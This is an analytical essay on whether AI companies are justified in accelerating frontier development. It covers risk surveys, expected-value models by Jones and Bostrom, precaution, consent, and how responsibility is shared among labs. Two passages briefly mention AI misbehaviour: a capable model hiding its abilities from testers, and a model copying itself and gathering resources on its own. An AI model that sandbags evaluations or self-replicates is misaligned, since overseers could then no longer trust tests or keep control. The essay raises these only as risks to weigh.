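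Competition law is one obstacle to going further, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult without the government's help. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, use speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

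On the third step, he welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments handle an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

Embedded evaluators could matter more if every leading developer had them. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. If only Anthropic had evaluators, OpenAI might learn that Anthropic had slowed down, but Anthropic would learn nothing from them about OpenAI.

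Better monitoring can also backfire at first. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies for which stopping is permanent, each unsure whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection then tempts each company to keep going until it sees the other stop, because waiting is less risky, and this can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

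## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe against earlier benefits

Regardless of how its rivals react, a company that speeds up AI accepts a risk of catastrophe in exchange for benefits that are likely and fairly near. A large share of AI researchers put the chance of that catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, although people often call it small.

Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51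 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, 2025).

Newer estimates are no more reassuring. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, though people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work in those fields. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business carried on as usual. But $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe in that study, and a single hurricane can cause that much damage.

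People at the companies give similar estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. In September 2026 a top Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

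These estimates are all opinions, and they vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that prominent researchers' estimates range from 99 per cent to effectively zero, and finds that those least familiar with AI safety worry least. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Still, this much disagreement makes a tiny estimate hard to justify. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the researchers who say 10 per cent are right is already assigning catastrophe a probability of at least 1 per cent.

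### Small shares of a large risk

The share that one person or one release adds can be tiny. Suppose a 10 per cent risk of extinction comes from 1,000 equal and independent steps, such as model releases and published discoveries. Each adds about 0.01 per cent, and whoever takes it can honestly call that negligible. But if all thousand round their share down to zero, nobody has counted a 10 per cent risk to everyone alive. In a population of 8.2 billion, each 0.01 per cent is 820,000 expected deaths. (Some harms appear only when many people act together, which makes the shares harder to work out.)

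As with marginal risk, people can lose track of the total risk by setting a limit for each step. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a Faust parameter, the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's own is 2 per cent for AI development as a whole. If companies accepted a 2 per cent risk with each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

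The usual way to weigh such risks against benefits is by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Judging whether a release is worth that risk requires quantifying its benefits too.

### Jones: what growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. He calls the risk figure completely made up. He wants to know how long people should keep using such an AI, and finds that they should continue as long as

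value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times a year's consumption of about $40,000. The threshold for stopping is ten times, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life that highly.

How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. People then keep the AI running for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. People then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, the right side of the inequality falls to 5, which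 is below 6, so people should never switch it on, whichever of these values γ has.

In a second model the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little in the lower rows because, when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Longer lives add a great deal because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't lose value as extra dollars do.

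The median researcher in the survey put the risk at 5 per cent, which is almost exactly the limit for growth alone when γ is 2. The mean of 16.2 per cent is far above that limit, but well below the 29 per cent that people should accept if AI also halves the death rate. The case for taking the risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth.

Jones notes that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, whereas many people think extinction is much worse. He also notes that his model leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses. A programming error at first hid some of the best pauses, but code corrected in August 2025 showed that pausing is optimal in some cases. This matters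 for acceleration because a company that speeds up AI changes when people get the benefits, but usually not whether they get them.

### Bostrom: years of life for people now alive

Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence now, compared with never launching it, raises average life expectancy if

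(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom compares launching to heart surgery, which may kill the patient on the table but offers many more years than leaving the disease alone. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom asks how long humanity should wait for safety research. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year makes the launch 2 percentage points safer. But in the model one person in 40 dies each year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about 2 per cent of the population. The best delay is therefore only eight months. It is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and zero if it starts at 5 per cent.

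One death per 40 people a year is more than three times the real rate, and would mean about 205 million deaths a year instead of about 62 million. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people die old. With today's death rate, the same reasoning would favour waiting until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent, instead of about 19, although the death rate would climb as the present population aged. A wait of eight months is therefore probably too short.

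In other versions of the model, acceleration is the better choice. In one, AGI is ten years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent. The best option, if it were available, would be to build AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, almost nine years ahead of schedule. This is because Bostrom assumes that safety research goes much faster once there is a real AGI to study. In his model, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months after AGI is built, compared with 5 per cent a year before. Nobody has observed such a burst of progress, and the plan also needs a developer that can hold back a finished AGI for 1.3 years, which is hard to imagine in a close race.

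### Whether future people count

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He has said that he would not endorse this approach all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this infuriating and thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to publish first, since policymakers may take its conclusions literally.

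Critics who commented on the paper objected that the living want their children to survive and humanity to continue, so a calculation of their interests should include those wishes. This objection doesn't require counting unborn people. One critic suggested asking any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. That is true, but people can care less about future generations than about their own and still care a great deal about whether there are any.

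Counting future people directly produces enormous numbers. Bostrom conservatively estimated in 2013 that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Häggström points out that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Some people who want faster AI consider this a reason to reject the whole approach, because it makes everyone now alive a negligible share of the total.

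Giving the future more weight can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on what the AI provides. When Jones does so for an AI that delivers infinite consumption, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would enjoy the longer lives too. But this assumes that they get longer lives only if people accept the risk now. If a safer AI could provide the same medicine 50 years later, almost all of those future people would still benefit, so they would lose very little from the delay.

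*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calculates that a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it is rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept a higher risk. An executive who hopes to live for centuries, and who decides when to launch, might therefore do so earlier than humanity should want.

### Where expected value strains

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, described a situation in which expected value gives no usable answer. Suppose there is a one-in-10 chance of a loss of 10, a one-in-100 chance of a loss of 100, a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Weitzman's dismal theorem says that something similar happens when extreme outcomes don't become unlikely fast enough and the harm they do has no upper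 limit. By that reasoning, society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger. A sensible answer requires a cap on the harm, and it depends heavily on where the cap is set. Jones's calculation avoids the problem because it treats extinction as the worst possible outcome and assigns it a finite loss.

Even finite stakes cause problems when they are large enough. In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However unlikely you find the promise, the stranger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look wise.

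Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that we should prefer a minute chance of something enormously good to a certain but much smaller good. His argument starts with the certain good, which is repeatedly swapped for something slightly less likely but far better. If every swap is an improvement, the minute chance left after enough swaps must be better than the original certainty. Bradley Monton disagrees in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who follow expected value can end up poor and near death for no good reason, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero.

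It is hard to know where to set the threshold for Monton's rule. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 dies within a day. A developer using a threshold like that could ignore the risk from each of the thousand steps described above by dividing the step in two.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), show that every theory has an unattractive implication. On reckless theories, it is better to give up any certain good for a minute chance of a big enough prize. On timid theories, it may be better to pass up any prize, however large, to avoid a minute increase in risk. The remaining theories reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Jones's model is timid when γ is above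 1, because the ceiling on wellbeing limits the risk that any amount of wealth can justify.

This dispute doesn't help AI developers much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. One person's contribution may be only one in a million, but people routinely take precautions against odds like that, and regulators expect them to. Häggström is more hesitant. He thinks the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk deserve very serious weight, but he won't call the risk forbidden because of that calculation alone.

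### Precaution, and the risks of delay

Precautionary rules are meant to work without exact probabilities. Under a mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective protection against serious environmental damage. Stricter rules forbid a potentially dangerous activity until someone shows that it is safe. Häggström wants a similar rule for AI that would require developers to show before deployment that the risk is small.

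The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strict precautionary rule forbids everything, because inaction has dangers too. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause on AI could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Governments might build oppressive surveillance to enforce the ban. A pause that comes too early might also leave people unwilling to accept a later one when they need it. These are reasons to compare the dangers of pausing with the dangers of continuing, and one set may turn out to be much smaller than the other.

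The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed a narrower rule: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad only when nobody can give reliable probabilities, some options could have intolerable outcomes, and people care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. A healthy 20-year-old might say the last condition holds for AI, but someone dying of cancer would not.

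Gardiner's rule is better suited to a government that could stop all developers than to a single company. The worst outcome is extinction whether Anthropic builds the next model or refuses and a rival builds it. The rule therefore gives no reason to prefer either option, and the company still has to estimate how likely extinction is under each.

### When the estimate itself is wrong

A safety report that puts a risk at one in a billion may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. Then

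P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's estimate.

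A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists once calculated, in about 30 steps, that the chance of a new particle collider turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake. It did contain one, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years, though the corrected risk was even lower.

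A physicist spoke of a probability of catastrophe below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a larger collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of the estimate being wrong is far greater than that.

Suppose an AI company calculates that a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If there is a 1 per cent chance that its reasoning is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction in that case, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 8,200 to about 830,000. Häggström argues that flaws are much more likely in reasoning about AI than in physics, because no set of tests covers everything users will ask a model to do, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers.

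Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters mainly when the estimated risk is very low. A small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10 per cent, and it lowers an estimate of 99 per cent. Having several independent arguments also makes an estimate less vulnerable to an error in any one of them. The safety case for the larger collider gave three reasons to expect black holes to do no harm, so two would remain if black holes failed to evaporate as theory predicts.

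### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. A report by Teller and two others, which Los Alamos issued in 1946, also found ignition very unlikely, but it ended by calling "further work on the subject highly desirable". By then the United States had already tested its first bomb, in July 1945, and dropped two on Japan the next month.

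The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, had told her the scientists would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. By her account, their calculations came out slightly below that. Bethe rejected the story and insisted that ignition had been impossible, not merely improbable. Compton gave no number in his own memoir. He wrote that the scientists had agreed never to build the bomb unless they firmly concluded that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

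If there was such a limit, it was stricter than an expected-value calculation required, at least if only people then alive were counted. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion of them amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war had killed more than 20,000 people a day on average, so shortening it by a single day would have been worth the risk. Counting people who might live later would have reversed this conclusion.

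Bethe's answer also leaves some risk, because even a proof of impossibility may contain a mistake. If his argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would have meant a one-in-300 chance of disaster, that alone put the risk above three in a million. He was right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 Los Alamos scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

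Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI went ahead with the release while saying in the accompanying technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research.

### Whether people have to agree

A choice that benefits people on average may still be unfair to those it leaves worse off. Suppose AI would add 20 years to every life but carries a 30 per cent risk of killing everyone. An 80-year-old who expects to live another 8 years without AI would expect 19.6 with it (70 per cent of 28). A 20-year-old who expects another 60 would expect only 56 (70 per cent of 80). The average for the two rises from 34 years to almost 38, but the younger person loses four expected years. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI sooner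 than people who are young and comfortable.

His comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. Häggström describes a taxi driver who asks the passengers' permission to jump a bridge that is starting to open, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. He complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake.

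But asking everyone isn't practical. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that if each person could veto a project, no large project could go ahead, and that anything less than a veto isn't really informed consent, because people who object can't opt out. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

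Some defenders of faster AI reply that nobody consents to delay either. They argue that if a government bans research that would have cured your cancer, it harms you as surely as someone who holds your surgeon at gunpoint. That may be a fair complaint against a ban, but it is much weaker against a company that decides not to build something. A scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure hasn't wronged the patients who die, whereas a factory that releases a carcinogen has wronged the people it makes ill. A company that builds a dangerous model is more like the factory, because it exposes people to a new danger.

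The available polls don't suggest that people have agreed to take this risk. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In another recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). An employee leaving Anthropic also accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

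Poll results don't count as anyone's consent or refusal, and people who fear a technology may still want their government to allow it. An elected legislature could decide that the benefits are worth the risk, as legislatures do for nuclear power and air travel. For AI, such a decision would only partly settle the question of consent, because the leading companies are American and most of the people they put at risk can't vote in American elections.

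## Dividing an outcome among many contributors

Several AI companies create this risk together, along with their investors and suppliers, so a critic of one company needs a way to work out its part. The problem with using counterfactual impact, which seems the natural measure, is that the counterfactual impacts of several contributors need not add up to what they bring about together.

The two cooks who oversalted the soup each have a counterfactual impact of zero, yet the soup is ruined. When an outcome needs both contributors, their impacts instead add up to more than the outcome. Suppose a vault opens only when two managers turn their keys, and both help a thief to take £1 million. If either had refused, the thief would have got nothing, so each has an impact of £1 million, for a total of twice what the thief took.

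In a hypothetical example, AI lab A would reach some capability on its own in 2030, lab B in 2031 and lab C in 2032. Without any of them, the world would reach it in 2040, so together they bring it forward by ten years. Removing A alone would delay the capability until 2031, so A's impact is one year. Removing B or C alone would cause no delay, because A would still reach it in 2030, so their impacts are zero. The three impacts add up to one year, so nine of the ten years are not attributed to any lab.

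Each of these figures is correct, but each compares the real world with one missing only a single lab. Adding them up doesn't give the labs' combined effect, because that requires a comparison with a world without all three. Lab B can truthfully say that it made no difference, but this isn't evidence that the industry made little difference.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a joint outcome so that the shares do add up. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever it adds at the moment it joins. Then average each one's credit over every possible order. For contributor i out of n, the Shapley value is

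φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of members in S, v(S) is what they would achieve by themselves, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Three labs can join in six orders. The table gives the years that each adds:

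| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Average** | **4.17** | **3.17** | **2.67** |

In the last order, C moves the date from 2040 to 2032, B then moves it to 2031, and A moves it to 2030. The averages add up to ten years, and more than half of that goes to B and C, whose counterfactual impact is zero.

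The example assumes that each lab's date doesn't depend on the others. Suppose instead that C mostly copies A and B, and would have needed until 2038 by itself. C's share then falls to 0.67 years, while A's rises to 5.17 and B's to 4.17. The counterfactual impacts are still 1, 0 and 0, so they don't reflect C's dependence on the other two.

### The case for using it

In *Shapley values*, Sempere argues that people who want to do good should use this rule instead of counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz, for example, invented calculus independently at about the same time. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero because the other would have invented it anyway, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. In another example, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release does all the damage, which Sempere puts at 10 million units. Each can say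 that the others would have released it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a million units of the harm.

The Shapley value can also be applied to hiring. If an organisation creates a job worth 100 units and has three equally good applicants with nothing else to do, each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, but the Shapley value gives the organisation 75 units and each applicant about 8. An engineer whom an AI company could easily replace would therefore get a small but nonzero share of what the job achieves.

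The rule's main mathematical attraction is that it alone meets four fairly mild conditions. The shares must add up to the total, equal contributors must get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything must get nothing. If the same people work on two separate projects, each person's share for both together must also equal the sum of their shares for each one.

Sempere believes that counterfactual impact leads to bad decisions as well as assigning credit oddly. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. If both give to project P, which needs $2,000, they produce 15 units of good. If they fund two smaller projects separately, they produce 10 units each, for a total of 20. But each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 in the first case, because P fails without either of them, and only 10 in the second. Someone who compared those figures would prefer the worse result. Each donor's Shapley value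 is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, which ranks the two cases correctly.

Alice can't choose between those two cases on her own, though. If she expects Bob to fund P, she should join him, because that produces 15 units and going elsewhere produces 10. If she expects him to fund a smaller project, she should fund the other one. But each may expect the other to fund P, so that neither switches, just as two AI companies may race because each expects the other to. Alice and Bob could get out of this situation by changing how they count credit or by talking to each other.

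### Credit and decisions

The Shapley value can mislead Alice if Bob has already sent his money to P. Her Shapley value is still 7.5 units for joining him and 10 for going elsewhere, but the world gets 15 units if she joins him and only 10 if she goes elsewhere.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had found the same fault in a simpler rule, which divides the total equally. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a hundred trapped miners who can be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Equal division credits you with twenty lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere, but the four would save all the miners without you, so if you join, ten people die unnecessarily. The Shapley value for five equal rescuers is also twenty lives each, so choosing by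 it leads to the same mistake.

According to *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Ord suggests applying Shapley values only while the other people's decisions are still open. Once Bob has paid, or the four rescuers are certain to act, one should treat their actions as part of the circumstances. That leaves only one person deciding, and for one person the Shapley value equals counterfactual impact.

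This repair works well for Alice but is harder to apply to an AI company. A company deciding whether to release a finished model next week can take its rivals' current models as given. But if it is deciding whether to spend the next three years racing, its rivals are still making the same decision and will respond to what it does. People who use the replacement excuse usually treat rivals' choices as settled in both cases.

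Even when every decision is still open, the Shapley value doesn't reliably tell people what to do. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* defends it with an example in which three teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of producing a covid vaccine. The chance that a particular team is the only one to succeed is 12.5 per cent. Those chances add up to 37.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 per cent. If each team counts only the cases in which it alone succeeds, all three may give up on a project that is well worth doing.

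A commenter replied that the 12.5 per cent figure is right for a team that knows the other two will go ahead, but that the team is more likely to be needed if they might drop out. The commenter also showed how relying on Shapley values can lead too many teams to try. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. One or two teams would produce an expected profit of 2, but three would produce only 1. With three teams, each still has a Shapley value of a third, so if every team joins whenever its share is positive, all three will join. Another commenter answered that the teams should compare their shares with what else the money could do, and that teams with the same aims could simply agree on how many should try.

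The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. In Sempere's example, a charity reminds people to get vaccinated and the government provides the vaccines. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, each of them essential.

The labs' shares also depend on who is on the list. Suppose all three need chips from one supplier and would get nowhere without them. Adding the supplier to the list gives it 7.17 of the ten years and reduces lab A's share from 4.17 to 1.33. If B and C merge instead, with no supplier on the list, A's share rises to 5.5. A's counterfactual impact remains one year in all of these versions. A company that wanted to look less responsible could therefore add its investors, electricity supplier and customers to the list, and each addition would be defensible because they all contributed.

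The Shapley value is much better suited to dividing credit or a bill among parties already identified than to deciding what to do next. Someone making that decision still has to ask what each option would change.

### When results come in jumps

That question is hard to answer when small contributions achieve nothing until there are enough of them. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises charity evaluators for "myopic marginalism", the assumption that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one did. That assumption holds for mosquito nets, since the thousandth net protects about as many people as the nine-hundredth.

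Judging each contribution by what it achieves on its own fails for a farmer whose boulders take two people to lift. The first worker she hires moves nothing, and the second makes it possible to move a boulder. If she judged the value of hiring by the first worker, she would never hire anyone. Côté and Steuwer think campaigns against oppressive customs are often like this. Foot-binding lasted for a thousand years in China because a family that gave it up alone harmed its daughter's chances of marriage. Each family that stopped early seemed to achieve nothing, but once a large enough minority had stopped, the custom ended within a generation.

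A joint slowdown in AI could work the same way. Suppose three leading companies will each slow down only if the other two do. A campaign that has persuaded two of them would have no visible effect yet, so an evaluator who looked only at past results would cut its funding.

In principle the Shapley value solves this problem by giving each of the three companies a third of the credit, but the evaluator has to know that it takes three. Côté and Steuwer point out that nobody knows in advance where a social practice's tipping point lies, and that past cases are a poor guide because each country and custom is different. They conclude that we should accept a much vaguer ranking of charities than evaluators like to publish. Estimates of a single AI company's impact call for similar caution where they depend on a tipping point, such as how many companies have to race before the rest give up on restraint.

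The philosopher Shelly Kagan is more optimistic about uncertain thresholds. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he describes a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy one change nothing, but one purchase in 25 makes the butcher order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a one-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, which comes to one chicken on average. More generally, if people's acts together do more harm than good, and each act is equally likely to trigger the harm, then each does more harm than good in expectation.

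This is a good reply to a small contributor, such as a subscriber who says that one more subscription can't affect what an AI company builds. If the company pays for an extra training run whenever it gains 100,000 subscribers, each subscription adds a hundred-thousandth of a run on average. But the reply works only if the chance of triggering the harm is about as large as Kagan assumes. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that this kind of reply fails. It would certainly fail for a customer who had good reason to think the butcher ignores small changes in sales.

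Lab B differs from the chicken buyer because it knows that A is ahead. But its impact is exactly zero only if A is certain to succeed. Suppose each lab has an independent 20 per cent chance of never reaching the capability. A's expected impact is then about 15 months, B's about five and C's about three. (These still don't add up to the expected total, which is 9.7 years.) So a company that says it will make no difference is claiming to be confident that its rivals will succeed, as well as that they intend to try.

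### Harming people together

Even if A really is certain to succeed, Parfit thought B's act could still be wrong. In his chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, so neither person harms him if we look only at the effects of each act. Parfit calls it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He says the mistake is to assume that only the effects of the single act matter. An act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

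We then need a rule for which acts belong to the set. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, Parfit would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. But suppose five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough to save the miners. The miners would drown if any two of the five stayed away. There are ten such pairs, and Parfit admits that no single smallest group saved the miners.

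For the three labs, the smallest group depends on how we describe the harm. If the harm is that the capability exists before 2040, the smallest group is all three. If the harm is that the capability arrives in 2030 instead of 2031, the group is A alone, and B and C are outside it, like Astaire. Critics who say that the industry is doing something terrible are probably thinking of the first harm, and a company that says it made no difference is probably thinking of the second. Even for the first harm, including C may seem too harsh if A's system did all the damage before C had built anything.

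Kagan doubts that an appeal to groups can guide anyone. If a group has a duty to stop, it isn't clear that each member inherits the duty, or what members should do when it conflicts with a duty of their own. Parfit himself gave up the appeal in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, where he writes that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough after all. He now thought that deciding who belongs to a group requires checking whose acts have real effects, so the appeal to groups depends on the appeal to the effects of single acts.

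Parfit still condemned the two gunmen. If each meant to kill and didn't know about the other, each deserves as much blame as a successful murderer. Parfit rejects the idea that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out, so they don't get half each. If he is right, even a perfect division of the ten years among the labs would not divide the blame for those years.

If the gunmen had agreed to shoot, Parfit blames each for the agreement, since it made the other more likely to fire. By the same reasoning, an AI company that has encouraged its rivals to race can't excuse its own racing by pointing to theirs, because it helped cause them to race.

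The hardest case for Parfit's later view is one in which the parties have no agreement and each has good reason to be certain that the others will act. He thinks that a party that would lose nothing by holding back has a reason to do so if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will too. But an AI company that holds back usually loses money and influence, and may make the outcome slightly worse if nobody joins in. The company then faces a coordination problem and has to estimate how likely the others are to join.

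The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks an act can matter to an outcome even if it makes no difference. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) uses a case adapted from Parfit. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop more, too little for him to feel. Nefsky argues that adding a pint can still help, because it makes progress towards relieving the men's thirst.

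Nefsky does not think taking part is enough. Suppose two people trying to feed two starving hikers have put $15 into a machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Someone who adds a quarter has joined in, but the hikers still get three bars, so the quarter does not help. Nefsky also distinguishes cases in which the outcome still depends on what people do from cases in which it is already settled. If a machine will fill the cart with water anyway, you have much less reason to give up your pint, or none.

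It isn't obvious in what sense your pint helps if the men feel exactly the same without it, and some philosophers think Nefsky's account doesn't explain this. But her distinction between open and settled outcomes is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the account. A company describes a settled outcome when it says AI will arrive whatever the company does. If AI's arrival depends on a handful of companies that are all still deciding, the outcome is open, even if none of them could change it alone.

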